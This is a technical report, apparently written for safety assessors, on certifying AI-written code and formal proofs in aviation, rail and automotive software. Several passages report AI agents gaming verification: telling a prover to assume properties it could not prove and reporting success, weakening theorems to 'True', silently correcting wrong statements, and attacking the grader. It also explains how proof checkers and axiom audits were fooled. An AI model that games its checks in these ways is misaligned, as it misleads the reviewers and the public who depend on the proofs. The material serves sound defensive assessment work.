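A counterexample would be a command that meets both assumptions and gives a result other than 7. No command meets both assumptions, so the statement is vacuously true. The agent could just as easily prove that the result is 8, and the proof checker would accept both theorems.

Such contradictions can be hard to see. Tolmach and Klaus discuss an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of how faithfully AI systems translate mathematical reasoning into formal notation. *FaithformBench* gave one system a deliberately wrong step to translate: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. In its Lean version, the system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. The translation reproduced the formulas exactly, but the fault was in the declaration of x, which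 a reviewer could easily skip.

### Three ways for a specification to be wrong

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls a formal specification faithful if it allows exactly the same pairs of inputs and outputs as the requirement it formalizes.

A formal specification is too weak if it allows pairs that the requirement forbids. The range rule is an example, and a vacuous theorem is the extreme case because it allows every pair. A small change in word order can make a specification too weak. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a calculus theorem that says a suitable function has a highest point, meaning that there is an x whose value is at least as great as the value at every y. If the translator swaps the order, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x whose value is at least as great", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts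 both versions as well-formed.

A formal specification can also contradict its requirement. Suppose a specification gives the exact result for every command, but someone types a limit as 35 instead of 25. The proof then fails for a correct program, which should alert the team. But if an AI agent writes both the program and the specification, it may change the program to match the specification, and the proof will succeed with the wrong limit in both.

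Finally, the requirement itself may be wrong, even if the formal version matches it perfectly. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an online essay, calls this the world-spec gap, to distinguish it from the gap between specification and program that a proof closes. A verification engineer can correct an error in translating the requirement, but an error in the requirement itself has to go back to the people who analysed the hazards.

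### A requirement that delayed braking

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the logic that controlled the aircraft's braking.

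The A320 could slow down using wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and ground spoilers, which are panels that reduce the wings' lift. Spoilers or reversers that deploy fully in flight can cause a crash, so the aircraft's systems first had to establish that it was on the ground.

| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main shock absorbers compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
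| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed |
| Wheel brakes, normal mode | Wheels on both sides turning faster than 80 per cent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated |

The crew had received a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew the approach faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilot tried the wheel brakes during those nine seconds, but they did not work. The spoilers and reversers deployed only once the left gear was down, and the wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 metres further on.

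The recorded behaviour fits the conditions in the table. The aircraft covered 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway, before its systems detected a landing. The speed, the tailwind and the water on the runway also lengthened the stopping distance.

The requirement for the reversers has to work in two directions:

- reversers can deploy ⇒ the aircraft is on the ground
- the aircraft is on the ground ⇒ reversers can deploy

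Two compressed shock absorbers are good evidence of a landing, so the condition satisfied the first statement. It did not satisfy the second, because it excluded an aircraft rolling on one set of wheels. A supplier could have proved that the software enabled the reversers exactly when both shock absorbers were compressed, and the theorem would have been true throughout the accident.

A looser condition might have allowed earlier braking in Warsaw, but it could also have made deployment in the air more likely. Engineers have to weigh those risks before anyone writes a formula, and they need a clear description to work from. The Main Commission's account of the flight links the wheel brakes to a wheel speed of 72 knots, but its description of the braking system says this condition did not apply to them. Two engineers who formalised different pages of the Commission's report would produce different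 specifications.

### How often AI writes the wrong specification

Agarwal and colleagues asked AI agents to write a Verus specification for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Verus is a verification tool for Rust. The agents had 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 per problem. The researchers then ran each specification on hidden examples of valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct results and wrong results. Many examples came from inputs that contestants had designed to break their rivals' programs. A specification passed only if it classified every example correctly.

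Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 per cent. Three open-weight models passed on between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent, but many of their specifications did not compile, so no assessor would have received them.

Specifications that only look right are a bigger problem for an assessor. When the researchers tested with only valid inputs and correct results, GPT-5.3 Codex passed on 77 per cent of the problems. Adding invalid inputs and wrong results reduced this to 58 per cent, so almost a fifth of its specifications accepted all the valid inputs and correct results but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong result.

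The researchers illustrate the faults with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. If the specification requires only that the returned position contain the number, the program could return any occurrence. Another faulty specification assumes that the list has no repeated entries, although the problem allows them. A program proved against it might fail on any list with repeats.

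Skill at programming did not prevent these errors. The researchers found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

These rates don't transfer directly to safety-critical software. Competition problems are more precise than most engineering requirements, and the benchmark excluded floating-point numbers, so a control law would probably be harder. But developers have since released stronger models.

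A successful proof is only weak evidence that the specification is good. In *VerusEval* (2026), fewer than half of the AI-written specifications that passed the verifier were provably equivalent to a reference version. Some of the others may also have been right, because failing to prove two specifications equivalent does not show that they differ.

Suppliers who want proofs about existing code face a further difficulty, because the code may be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this by giving three models requirements paired with faulty programs and asking them to write contracts for Frama-C, a tool for verifying C code. A correct contract would make the proof fail and reveal the fault. Each model wrote a correct contract for only about a quarter of the programs. GPT-5.5 produced more well-formed contracts and more failed proofs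 than the other two, but many proofs failed for reasons unrelated to the requirement, such as an error in the contract.

### Errors that AI corrects or hides

The 3ˣ example is a case of silent correction, in which a system turns a wrong statement into a provable one without telling anyone. According to Tolmach and Klaus, *FaithformBench* found this in every specially trained translation system it tested, and most of all in the systems best at translating correct statements.

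*LeanSide* (2026) found the same pattern in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The system had instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong, but it often corrected small slips.

Other teams will design hardware, tests and maintenance procedures from the same requirements document. If the agent silently corrects an obvious mistake only in the formal version, those teams won't learn about it.

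Agents have also evaded proofs they could not complete. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent that wrote encryption software in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for verification. When it could not prove some properties, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the team banned the practice. The agent then excluded many parts of the code from the proof. The CompCert translation described earlier also had 1,091 theorem statements reduced to "True". Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement.

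AI agents benefit much more from being given a correct specification than from writing their own. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested agents on fixing reported problems in real software. Writing their own specifications and proving their code against them did not help. When given a correct specification, the agents solved between 94.0 and 96.2 per cent of the problems, depending on the verification tool, up from 85.0 per cent. This gives suppliers a good reason to put the money they save on proofs into better specifications.

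Specifications were already unreliable before AI wrote them. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes an error in ProofNet, a collection of formal statements that researchers use as a reference. One statement covered only complex numbers, although the original text also covered real numbers. Experts corrected the statement in a later version.

### What a supplier should claim

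Tolmach and Klaus use a queue shared by several processes to illustrate the choices engineers must make before a proof. Among other things, engineers must decide whether to prove that items leave in the order they arrived or that no process can block the others, and whether memory can run out. Tolmach and Klaus regard these as engineering problems that people can solve, and criticise proofs whose models and specifications nobody has reviewed.

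Keles is more pessimistic. He argues that people trusted claims such as "a formally verified compiler" because the field held such work to a high standard and researchers' reputations depended on it. Other researchers also reviewed the best-known projects extensively and built on them, and they still found bugs. By his rough estimate, AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which makes it harder to validate in these ways. He wants people to state which properties of their software they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified". He also doubts that software close to its users has a single definition of correctness.

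His doubt barely applies to the angle limiter, because engineers can define every result. It applies more to a condition such as "the aircraft has landed", which has several reasonable definitions with different risks.

The dispute over "verified" encryption software supports his point about wording. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counts sixteen vulnerabilities in six projects, with causes that include wrong formal specifications and code outside the proofs. Writing for Cryspen, whose verification tools the article criticises, Bhargavan (2026) also accepts in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers should explain what they verified, against which specification and under which assumptions. An assessor can require this from every supplier. For the limiter, the supplier would give the exact definition of the result, including the rule for an invalid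 sensor reading. It would also state the assumptions that the surface starts within its limits and that the sensor reports its own faults.

### The assessor's checks

The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trace requirements to theorems | Requirements without a theorem, assumptions without a source | Theorems that are too weak |
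| Look for vacuity | Contradictory assumptions | Assumptions that are consistent but too narrow |
| Mutate the code | Behaviour that no theorem constrains | Functions that the code lacks |
| Run the specification on examples | Wrong results that it accepts, right results that it rejects | Cases that nobody thought of |
| Compare with a second formalisation | One author's misreadings | Misreadings that both authors share |
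| Ask a domain expert | Wrong or missing requirements | Subtle errors in the notation |

To trace the requirements, the assessor starts with the requirements document and links each requirement to at least one theorem, and each assumption in the proof to a document that justifies it. Software can produce these links. Wei and colleagues' system records a path from every requirement to the code and the formal models, including all 81 requirements for a robot that searches for gas leaks. But a link from "follow the pilot's command, up to 25 degrees" to the range rule would look correct, even though the rule covers only the limit. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* recommends linking individual phrases to parts of the formula. The assessor would then see that nothing in the formula corresponds to "follow the pilot's command".

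To check for vacuity, the assessor asks for a specific input that satisfies all of a theorem's preconditions. A command of 10 works for the limiter, but no input works for the theorem about 7. Asking for several ordinary inputs is better, because a precondition that only a command of 0 satisfies is consistent but almost useless. In *VerusEval*, hardly any AI-written specifications had impossible preconditions. The check will therefore rarely find a problem, but it is worth doing because it takes little time and a vacuous theorem gives no assurance about the software.

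Mutation means making deliberate errors in the program to see whether the specification rules them out. If an engineer changes the limiter's last line to "return 0" and the range rule is still provable, the specification is too weak. Some changes, such as replacing "cmd > 25" with "cmd >= 25", do not alter any result, so the proof should still succeed.

The assessor should not accept a broken proof as a sign that the specification caught the error, because harmless changes also break proofs about compiled code. Better evidence is an input for which the altered program violates the specification, or a proof that the program violates it. Google DeepMind obtained such evidence when it put two old bugs back into its Signal program. Engineers can also mutate the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a tool, SpecGen,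 that weakens preconditions to reduce vacuity. If the proof succeeds without a precondition, the supplier can delete that precondition and have a stronger theorem.

Testing a specification on examples requires both right and wrong results. For a command of 40, the limiter's specification should accept a result of 25 and reject −25. Existing test cases provide right results, and old bug reports and accident reports provide wrong ones. A landing on one set of wheels would be a good example for braking logic, but only if someone thought to include it and knew what the aircraft should do.

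To produce a second formalisation, another author works from the same requirement without seeing the first version. An agent then tries to prove the two equivalent. In *VerusEval*, comparing specifications with a second contract flagged 1,666 of the 1,672 that examples had flagged. But that second contract was a trusted reference. A supplier has no such reference, so a disagreement shows only that at least one version is wrong.

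The domain expert's main task is to question the requirement, for instance by asking what happens if one wheel touches down before the other. Few flight-control or brake engineers read Lean, so the supplier should give them tables, examples and a plain-language translation of the formal specification. AI can help with the translation. Only four of the 40 misrepresented steps in *LeanSide* involved an error in translating the formal version back into words. The translating agent should not see the original requirement, because it might repeat that instead of translating the specification.

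If the supplier changes an approved specification, the assessor needs to know whether the change made it stronger or weaker. The assessor could use the method in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), where at least two researchers independently compared each AI-edited contract with the original and labelled its conditions equivalent, stronger or weaker. A weaker guarantee or an added assumption should trigger a new review.

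### Whether AI can do the checking

AI reduces the human work in most of these checks. An agent can draft the trace, search for inputs that satisfy the preconditions, test hundreds of altered programs and write a second formalisation. Mutation benefits most, because each altered program may need a new proof attempt, which was too much work when people wrote the proofs. AI helps less with examples. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models struggled to find inputs that break an almost correct program, so they relied on examples from human contestants.

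Expert review still takes almost as much work, because the expert has to think about the aircraft, train or car. Chechik and Kang, reporting on a September 2025 research seminar, expect writing and maintaining specifications to become an essential skill for software engineers. A supplier with plenty of computing power but no engineers with this skill would gain little from the automated checks, because nobody there could act on the results.

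An AI check may not be independent of an AI author. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that were wrong, or about 26 per cent. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a large specification, and a check misses 26 per cent of them. If a second check also misses 26 per cent, but at random, about 7 errors remain. If it misses the same errors as the first, all 26 remain, even though the supplier now has a second favourable report.

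Using a different model should help, but both models may have been trained on the same texts. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to specify how Etcd, a widely used database, implements a protocol called Raft. Claude returned essentially the specification from the published Raft paper, and it had little to do with Etcd's code. Another model trained on the paper could make the same mistake, and the two specifications would then agree despite both being wrong.

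Ambiguous requirements also cause shared errors, and they mislead people too, according to *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*. For example, "Limit the change to 2 degrees" could mean per cycle or per second. Two authors who both assume the usual meaning will agree, even if the engineer meant something else.

An assessor should not count two specifications from the same model as independent. Two specifications from different developers' models deserve some weight if neither model saw the other's version or the code, and if a named engineer resolved every disagreement. Even then, a person who wrote neither version should review the final specification against the requirement. When the versions disagree because the requirement is ambiguous, the engineer should rewrite the requirement as well as the formula, since programmers and testers also rely on the requirement.

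## Checking the proof and deciding which tools must be qualified

An invalid proof gets no certification credit, even if the specification is faithful. Nobody can check millions of lines of proof by hand, so an assessor has to rely on tools and decide which of them need evidence that they work correctly.

### Why the AI may not need qualification

A software tool can put an error into a product or fail to detect one. In aviation, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020).

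A proof checker verifies every step of a proof written by an AI agent. Under the aviation rule, the checker must be qualified but the agent need not be. DO-330, the aviation document on tool qualification, includes an FAQ on using a qualified tool to verify the outputs of an unqualified one, so its drafters expected such arrangements.

Denney and Fischer proposed the same arrangement for a program that generated navigation code in their 2005 paper *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software*. They proved safety properties of each generated program, such as that it never reads outside an array, instead of qualifying the generator. They had to trust only the safety rules, the program that turned code into statements to prove, and the proof checker. An error in the generator or the theorem prover, their two largest components, could not make an unsafe program look safe.

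Qualifying the AI itself would be close to impossible. A tool that writes level A code which nobody checks has to meet all 76 of DO-330's objectives. Some of these cover how the tool's makers developed it, and a supplier could hardly produce that evidence for a large language model.

The argument depends on four conditions. The checker must examine everything the supplier claims credit for; a proof of the limiter's range rule, for example, does not cover running time or unreachable code. The checker must receive the program and the theorem that the assessor approved. The agent must not be able to alter the checker or its report. The checker must reject every invalid proof.

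### How each sector classifies tools

DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on the software level and on which of three criteria the tool meets. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* sets them out:

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the tool's output goes into the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
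| 2: the tool could miss an error, and its result justifies dropping some other process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could miss an error, and its result justifies nothing further | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-5 has only 14 objectives and treats the tool as a black box, requiring no evidence about how it was developed. At TQL-1 to TQL-4, the supplier must also consider the tools used to build and verify the tool, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains. If developers used formal methods to build a tool at these levels, the FAA expects the tool's qualification plan to list the objectives affected.

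EN 50716 requires rail suppliers to classify their tools too. Class T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code. Class T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss a defect but cannot create one. Class T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the executable code, so the supplier needs evidence that the output is correct or that other measures will detect a failure.

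ISO 26262 classifies each tool used to develop a car by whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one and, if so, how likely it is that something else in the process would prevent or reveal the malfunction. High confidence that the malfunction would be prevented or detected gives tool confidence level TCL1, medium confidence gives TCL2, and low confidence gives TCL3. A tool that cannot affect safety is also TCL1. TCL1 tools need no qualification. For the other two levels at ASIL D, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard.

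### One function under all three schemes

Suppose an AI agent writes the angle limiter, a function at the highest integrity level, along with a Lean proof that the limiter meets its exact specification. Lean checks the proof, and the supplier wants to drop the unit tests.

| Tool | Aviation, level A | Rail, SIL 4 | Cars, ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, when writing the code | TQL-1, or no qualification if the proof and reviews verify the code | T3, with the proof, reviews and tests to detect failures | TCL1, if the proof and reviews give high confidence of detection |
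| Agent, when writing the proof | No qualification | T2, with the checker to detect failures | TCL1, if the checker gives high confidence of detection |
| Proof checker | TQL-5 or TQL-4 | T2 | TCL3 if nothing else would reveal an invalid proof |
| Program that translates the code into Lean | TQL-5 or TQL-4 | T2 | TCL3 if nothing else would reveal a wrong translation |

The translator is easy to overlook. If it misreads an instruction, Lean checks a valid proof about a different program.

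In aviation, the proof checker's tool qualification level (TQL) depends on which verification activities the supplier drops. If the proof replaces only tests that would have shown the same property, criterion 3 seems to apply, which gives TQL-5. If the supplier also uses the proof to justify dropping something else, such as a code review, criterion 2 applies and the level rises to TQL-4. A supplier that intends to fly level A code without unit tests would be wise to plan for TQL-4 and agree on the level with the certification authority early.

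In rail, the mandatory component tests give the assessor a second chance to notice a faulty proof, but they also reduce the supplier's savings. In cars, a second proof checker could justify a lower confidence level for the first if the two are unlikely to fail together.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that aerospace projects usually leave the compiler unqualified because tests of the application verify the compiler's output. A supplier that drops tests weakens that justification.

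### Flaws in the proof checker

In the summer of 2026, people working with AI found at least five ways to make Lean accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true. Any other statement follows from False, including that a faulty limiter is correct. In 2025 Kleppmann had called it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker, reasoning that the checker is small and itself verified.

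The best-known case began on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, had also accepted the disproof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Kumar had combined the flaw in Lean with an unrelated one in nanoda.

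The table below combines that case with those in *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), both from The Lean Language Reference. Comparator re-checks a finished proof outside the program that built it, and Lean4Lean is a second independent checker.

| Fixed in 2026 | Flaw | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A malicious program running in the same process could trick the kernel | Comparator |
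| 28 July | The kernel did not fully check certain nested data types | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| 21 August | Whether the kernel treated two terms as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Nanoda |
| 21 August | The kernel skipped a safeguard for some malformed terms | Probably Lean4Lean; nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow on a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory | Nanoda |

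An OpenAI researcher reported the three August flaws, which the company's internal models had helped find. Other flaws lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that a bug in a function that cuts up text made Lean mark an absurdly short proof as checked. The firm came across the bug while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6.

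Machine Logic notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) points out that the August flaws need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. This gives an assessor little reassurance, because the Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the "malicious" category, alongside deliberate attempts to mislead.

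Tool qualification would probably not have caught these flaws. *Lean4Lean* (2024) observes that bugs of this kind are rare and usually occur where the developer did not consider an error possible. A TQL-5 qualification tests the checker from the outside on its intended use, so the tests would be unlikely to include a malformed term that triggers such a bug. A supplier could add harder tests from the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean checkers on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject.

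A second checker helps more, but no single one protects against every flaw in the table. Nanoda missed one of them. Lean4Lean is written in Lean, so it shares the memory management that contained another. Kumar's disproof also shows that someone who knows both checkers can attack them together. At level A, using the official kernel and two independent checkers seems a reasonable precaution, since it mostly adds computing time.

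A supplier should also keep every proof in a form that can be checked again. When developers fix a flaw in the kernel, the supplier can recheck the stored proofs with the corrected version and learn whether any depended on the flaw. The supplier would still have to show that the new version of the checker is fit for use.

### Added axioms and unfinished steps

An agent can also obtain a worthless proof without any bug, because Lean accepts whatever axioms the author adds:

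```lean
axiom small_command : ∀ x : Int, x ≤ 25
```

This axiom states that every integer is at most 25. With it, Lean would accept a proof that the limiter never returns more than 25, even if the function returned every command unchanged.

An axiom audit exposes this. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Three standard axioms are harmless. An entry called `sorryAx` means the proof has an unfinished step, and any other axiom needs a justification. For the example above, the list would include `small_command`.

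The audit has to read the list of axioms directly from Lean. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a project whose audit used to take the list from the log that Lean prints while building a proof. A proof file can print its own text to that log, and the audit accepted a proof of False with a forged list. The project now uses a separate program to examine the dependencies, and tests that the program rejects a false axiom.

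Older versions of Lean had a bug that made the audit more important. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, before version 4.20.0, one search command could report success without the kernel checking the theorem in the ordinary way, and without the usual warning about unfinished steps. Researchers had seen an AI prover exploit the bug. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), an audit removed 4 apparent solutions at one search budget and 8 at another. Two other AI provers produced no such proofs, so whether this happens depends on the model.

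Passing the audit is necessary, but it does not guarantee that a proof is valid. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) records a kernel flaw that allows a proof of False without any axioms.

### Tools that rely on a solver

The solver-based tools described earlier have no small kernel. If the solver finds an input that violates the contract, an engineer can run the program on it. But the supplier relies on the solver's result that no such input exists, which gives the engineer nothing to inspect.

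Philipp (2026) notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that the widely used solver z3 alone has had dozens of bugs that could produce wrong answers. DO-330 bases a tool's qualification level on how the supplier uses it, not on how much code it contains, so a solver with a long history of such bugs could be assigned TQL-5, the same level as a small kernel.

Certificates offer a way out. The solver writes down why no solution exists, and a small checker verifies the explanation. Suppose *x* and *y* are each true or false, and a solver reports that these four conditions cannot all hold:

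1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The certificate has two steps. If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true, which breaks condition 2, so *x* must be true. Condition 3 then makes *y* true, which breaks condition 4. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker does not have to search for them and can be simple enough to verify.

Philipp had AI agents build verified checkers for certificates of this kind, along with a version of z3 that writes them. When he applied them to Verus, the Rust verification tool, the checkers certified all 3,726 answers that Verus needed for 20 pieces of software. The checking took about as long as the original verification. The project also found faults in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. But the 20 pieces of software were the project's own checkers and examples, so the result is weak evidence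 that the method would work on a supplier's code. Users must also still trust the part of Verus that first translates the Rust program.

Lean users can also enlarge the trusted code by letting a proof run a long calculation as compiled code and accept the result. This is faster, but it requires trusting Lean's compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that bugs in this method have produced proofs of False. The axiom audit shows which proofs use it, but independent checkers cannot verify them. An assessor could reasonably refuse such proofs at the highest levels or ask for a separate justification.

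### An author that searches for flaws

Tool qualification is based on the assumption that errors are accidental. A person who writes one proof is unlikely to trigger an obscure bug in the checker by chance, but an agent that retries until the checker accepts something is more likely to trigger one.

Suppose the limiter is faulty, so the theorem about it is false, and each attempted proof has a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted because of a flaw in the checker. In a million independent attempts, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. The supplier sees only the attempt that succeeded. An agent that had learned which flaws it could exploit would need far fewer attempts.

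*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that agents in a July 2026 evaluation attacked the program that graded them before they attacked anything else. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a wager between formal-methods researchers, one of the two bettors expects more cheating because developers train models on theorem proving, which consistently produces models that cheat.

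Philipp tested his own system by attacking it. The verified checker rejected all five false certificates, but the surrounding process accepted all seven tests that checked nothing, all three changes to the code that prints the verdict, and two of three edits to protected specifications. He fixed these gaps, but cautions that he retested the system with the same attacks. In an earlier version, swapping the two exit commands of a verified checker would make it print "verified" for every proof it rejected.

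The assessor should therefore examine the whole path from the agent to the verdict. *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of checks of increasing strength:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | Rejects wrong or missing steps in the theorem itself |
| Axiom audit | Reveals added axioms and unfinished steps anywhere beneath the theorem |
| Replay with lean4checker | Catches theorems that a program inserted without a kernel check |
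| Comparator | Confirms that the theorem matches an approved statement, and contains malicious code |

To use comparator, someone the assessor trusts writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. A Lean file can run arbitrary programs while Lean processes it, so comparator builds the agent's proof inside a sandbox that limits what the file can do to the computer. It then exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the data through the kernel and checks that the proved theorem matches the statement in the trusted file. Reservoir's *Comparator* explains that users can add nanoda as a second kernel.

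*Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator only for high-risk cases such as competitions with large rewards, and level A software is surely such a case. Even with comparator, the user has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator's own code, the sandbox and the approved statement. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* adds that no proof can remove the need to assume that the logic is consistent. In practice, inconsistency is a much smaller worry than bugs in the programs.

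The final check should run on a computer that the agent cannot reach. Philipp's protective tools ran under the same user account as the agents, and he acknowledges that a determined agent could have disabled them.

### Proofs too long to read

The 2026 proofs about compiled code run to millions of lines, and an assessor may feel uneasy about approving something nobody has read. *Ripple* (Chen and Huang, 2026) faced the same problem in mathematics, with about 768,000 lines of Lean written mostly by AI agents. It relies on Lean's kernel and an axiom audit, and it uncovered gaps in published proofs that human readers had missed.

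A reviewer needs to read the theorem, every definition it uses, and every assumption and axiom, but not the proof steps, so the proof's length matters less. In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) organised a project on programs for graphics processors around this division. Experts fixed the model of the hardware and the meaning of each operation before any agent started work. Agents then wrote the proofs, and the researchers trusted their output "for nothing". Nine of ten programs from widely used software passed, and the tenth had a real bug. An assessor could ask a supplier to freeze its definitions in the same way, because an agent that can change a definition can change what the theorem means.

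Nobody would spot a few lines that deliberately exploit the kernel in a proof of millions of lines, which is another reason to use several checkers. An assessor may also want to know why a particular line of code is safe. Denney and Fischer found that engineers have little interest in proofs that do not refer back to the program, so their system linked each proved condition to the lines it concerned and explained it in English. Agents could write such explanations today. These would help a reviewer navigate the proof, but they should not count as evidence, because no checker verifies them.

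### When one model writes everything

DO-178C's definition of independence allows a tool to stand in for a second person in verification. If one model writes both the code and its proof, a qualified checker can therefore independently verify the code against the specification. The checker cannot verify that the specification matches the requirement, so a human still needs to review that in case the model misread the requirement when writing both the specification and the code.

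The same problem arises if AI also writes the checking tools. In Philipp's project, agents wrote the checkers, their specifications and their tests. One specification went through six independent reviews. Four found serious errors, although the agents' own tool had reported complete success each time. In one case, a reviewer built a file that made the system certify a false result, because two programs read the same unusual symbol differently. For another component, the agents' tests missed 15 of 18 deliberately planted errors.

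AI reviewers can still be useful if they look for specific failures. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, the project ran four hostile reviews in separate AI sessions with different instructions. These reviews found the forged axiom list and a rounding error that gave a limit of 10,000 steps instead of the exact 10,001. An assessor can accept a counterexample from any source, because anyone can run it and see the failure. A report that an AI reviewer found nothing wrong deserves much less weight.

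For each item of evidence, the assessor should ask who or what wrote it, what checked it, and whether the author could have influenced the check. If a supplier lets one model write the code, specification, proof and audit program, all four may agree because they share the same mistake.

### What standards bodies say about AI tools

Rail has the most specific guidance. In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716 about AI, with publication planned for April 2027. It adds explanations but no new technical requirements. The draft states that tools in all three classes, T1 to T3, may contain AI. It also states that the software architecture table, which does not recommend AI at SIL 1 to 4, does not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code. This should prevent the misreading described earlier, in which an assessor rejects a proof because an AI agent wrote it.

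The draft treats generative AI as a development aid that can write code, draft test cases and compare test results with expectations. It also discusses how to validate the output, keep roles independent and ensure that the people involved are competent. It does not say that a proof checker is enough to validate an AI tool's output, so a supplier would still have to argue this from the general rules for T2 and T3 tools.

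In aviation, the FAA and EASA rely on DO-178C and DO-330, which were published in 2011, before AI agents could write software. Neither has separate rules for tools that contain AI, so an AI agent that writes code falls under the same three criteria as any other code generator. Car makers may get more specific rules from the ISO 22440 draft, which has an appendix on AI tools, and from the revision of part 8 of ISO 26262.

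CENELEC's draft also asks suppliers to plan for AI tools that change or disappear. If a tool depends on an evolving model or an online service, the supplier should record the versions it used and consider keeping local copies, so that it can reproduce the work years later. A machine-checked proof makes this easier because the supplier can store the proof, the definitions and the checker, then recheck the proof without the model that wrote it. The supplier would need a capable model again only to repair the proof after a change to the software, and could use a different one.

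## Checking that the proved program is the one that runs, and choosing the tests that remain

A checked proof applies to one program and one description of the machine it runs on. The assessor still has to find out whether the equipment contains that program and whether the real machine matches the description.

If the proof is about compiled code, comparing bytes shows whether the proved program is the one that runs, which takes far less work than choosing the remaining tests. For Ebner's JavaScript engine, a separate program checks that the file in the proof matches the executable byte for byte, and recompiling the source code produces the same bytes. A supplier should repeat the comparison after loading the software into the equipment, because the proof doesn't cover a program that someone patched at the last minute.

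### From the source code to the control surface

The angle limiter is one part of the system that connects the pilot's hand to the control surface. A proof about the limiter depends on assumptions about every other part.

| Link | What the proof takes for granted | Evidence from outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Source code to compiled code | The compiler preserves the meaning of the C code, unless the proof is about the compiled code | Tests of the compiled program, or a verified compiler |
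| Processor | Each instruction does what the processor description states | Runs of the same instructions on the description and on the chip |
| Operating system | It keeps the program's memory intact and runs the program on time | Proofs or tests of the operating system |
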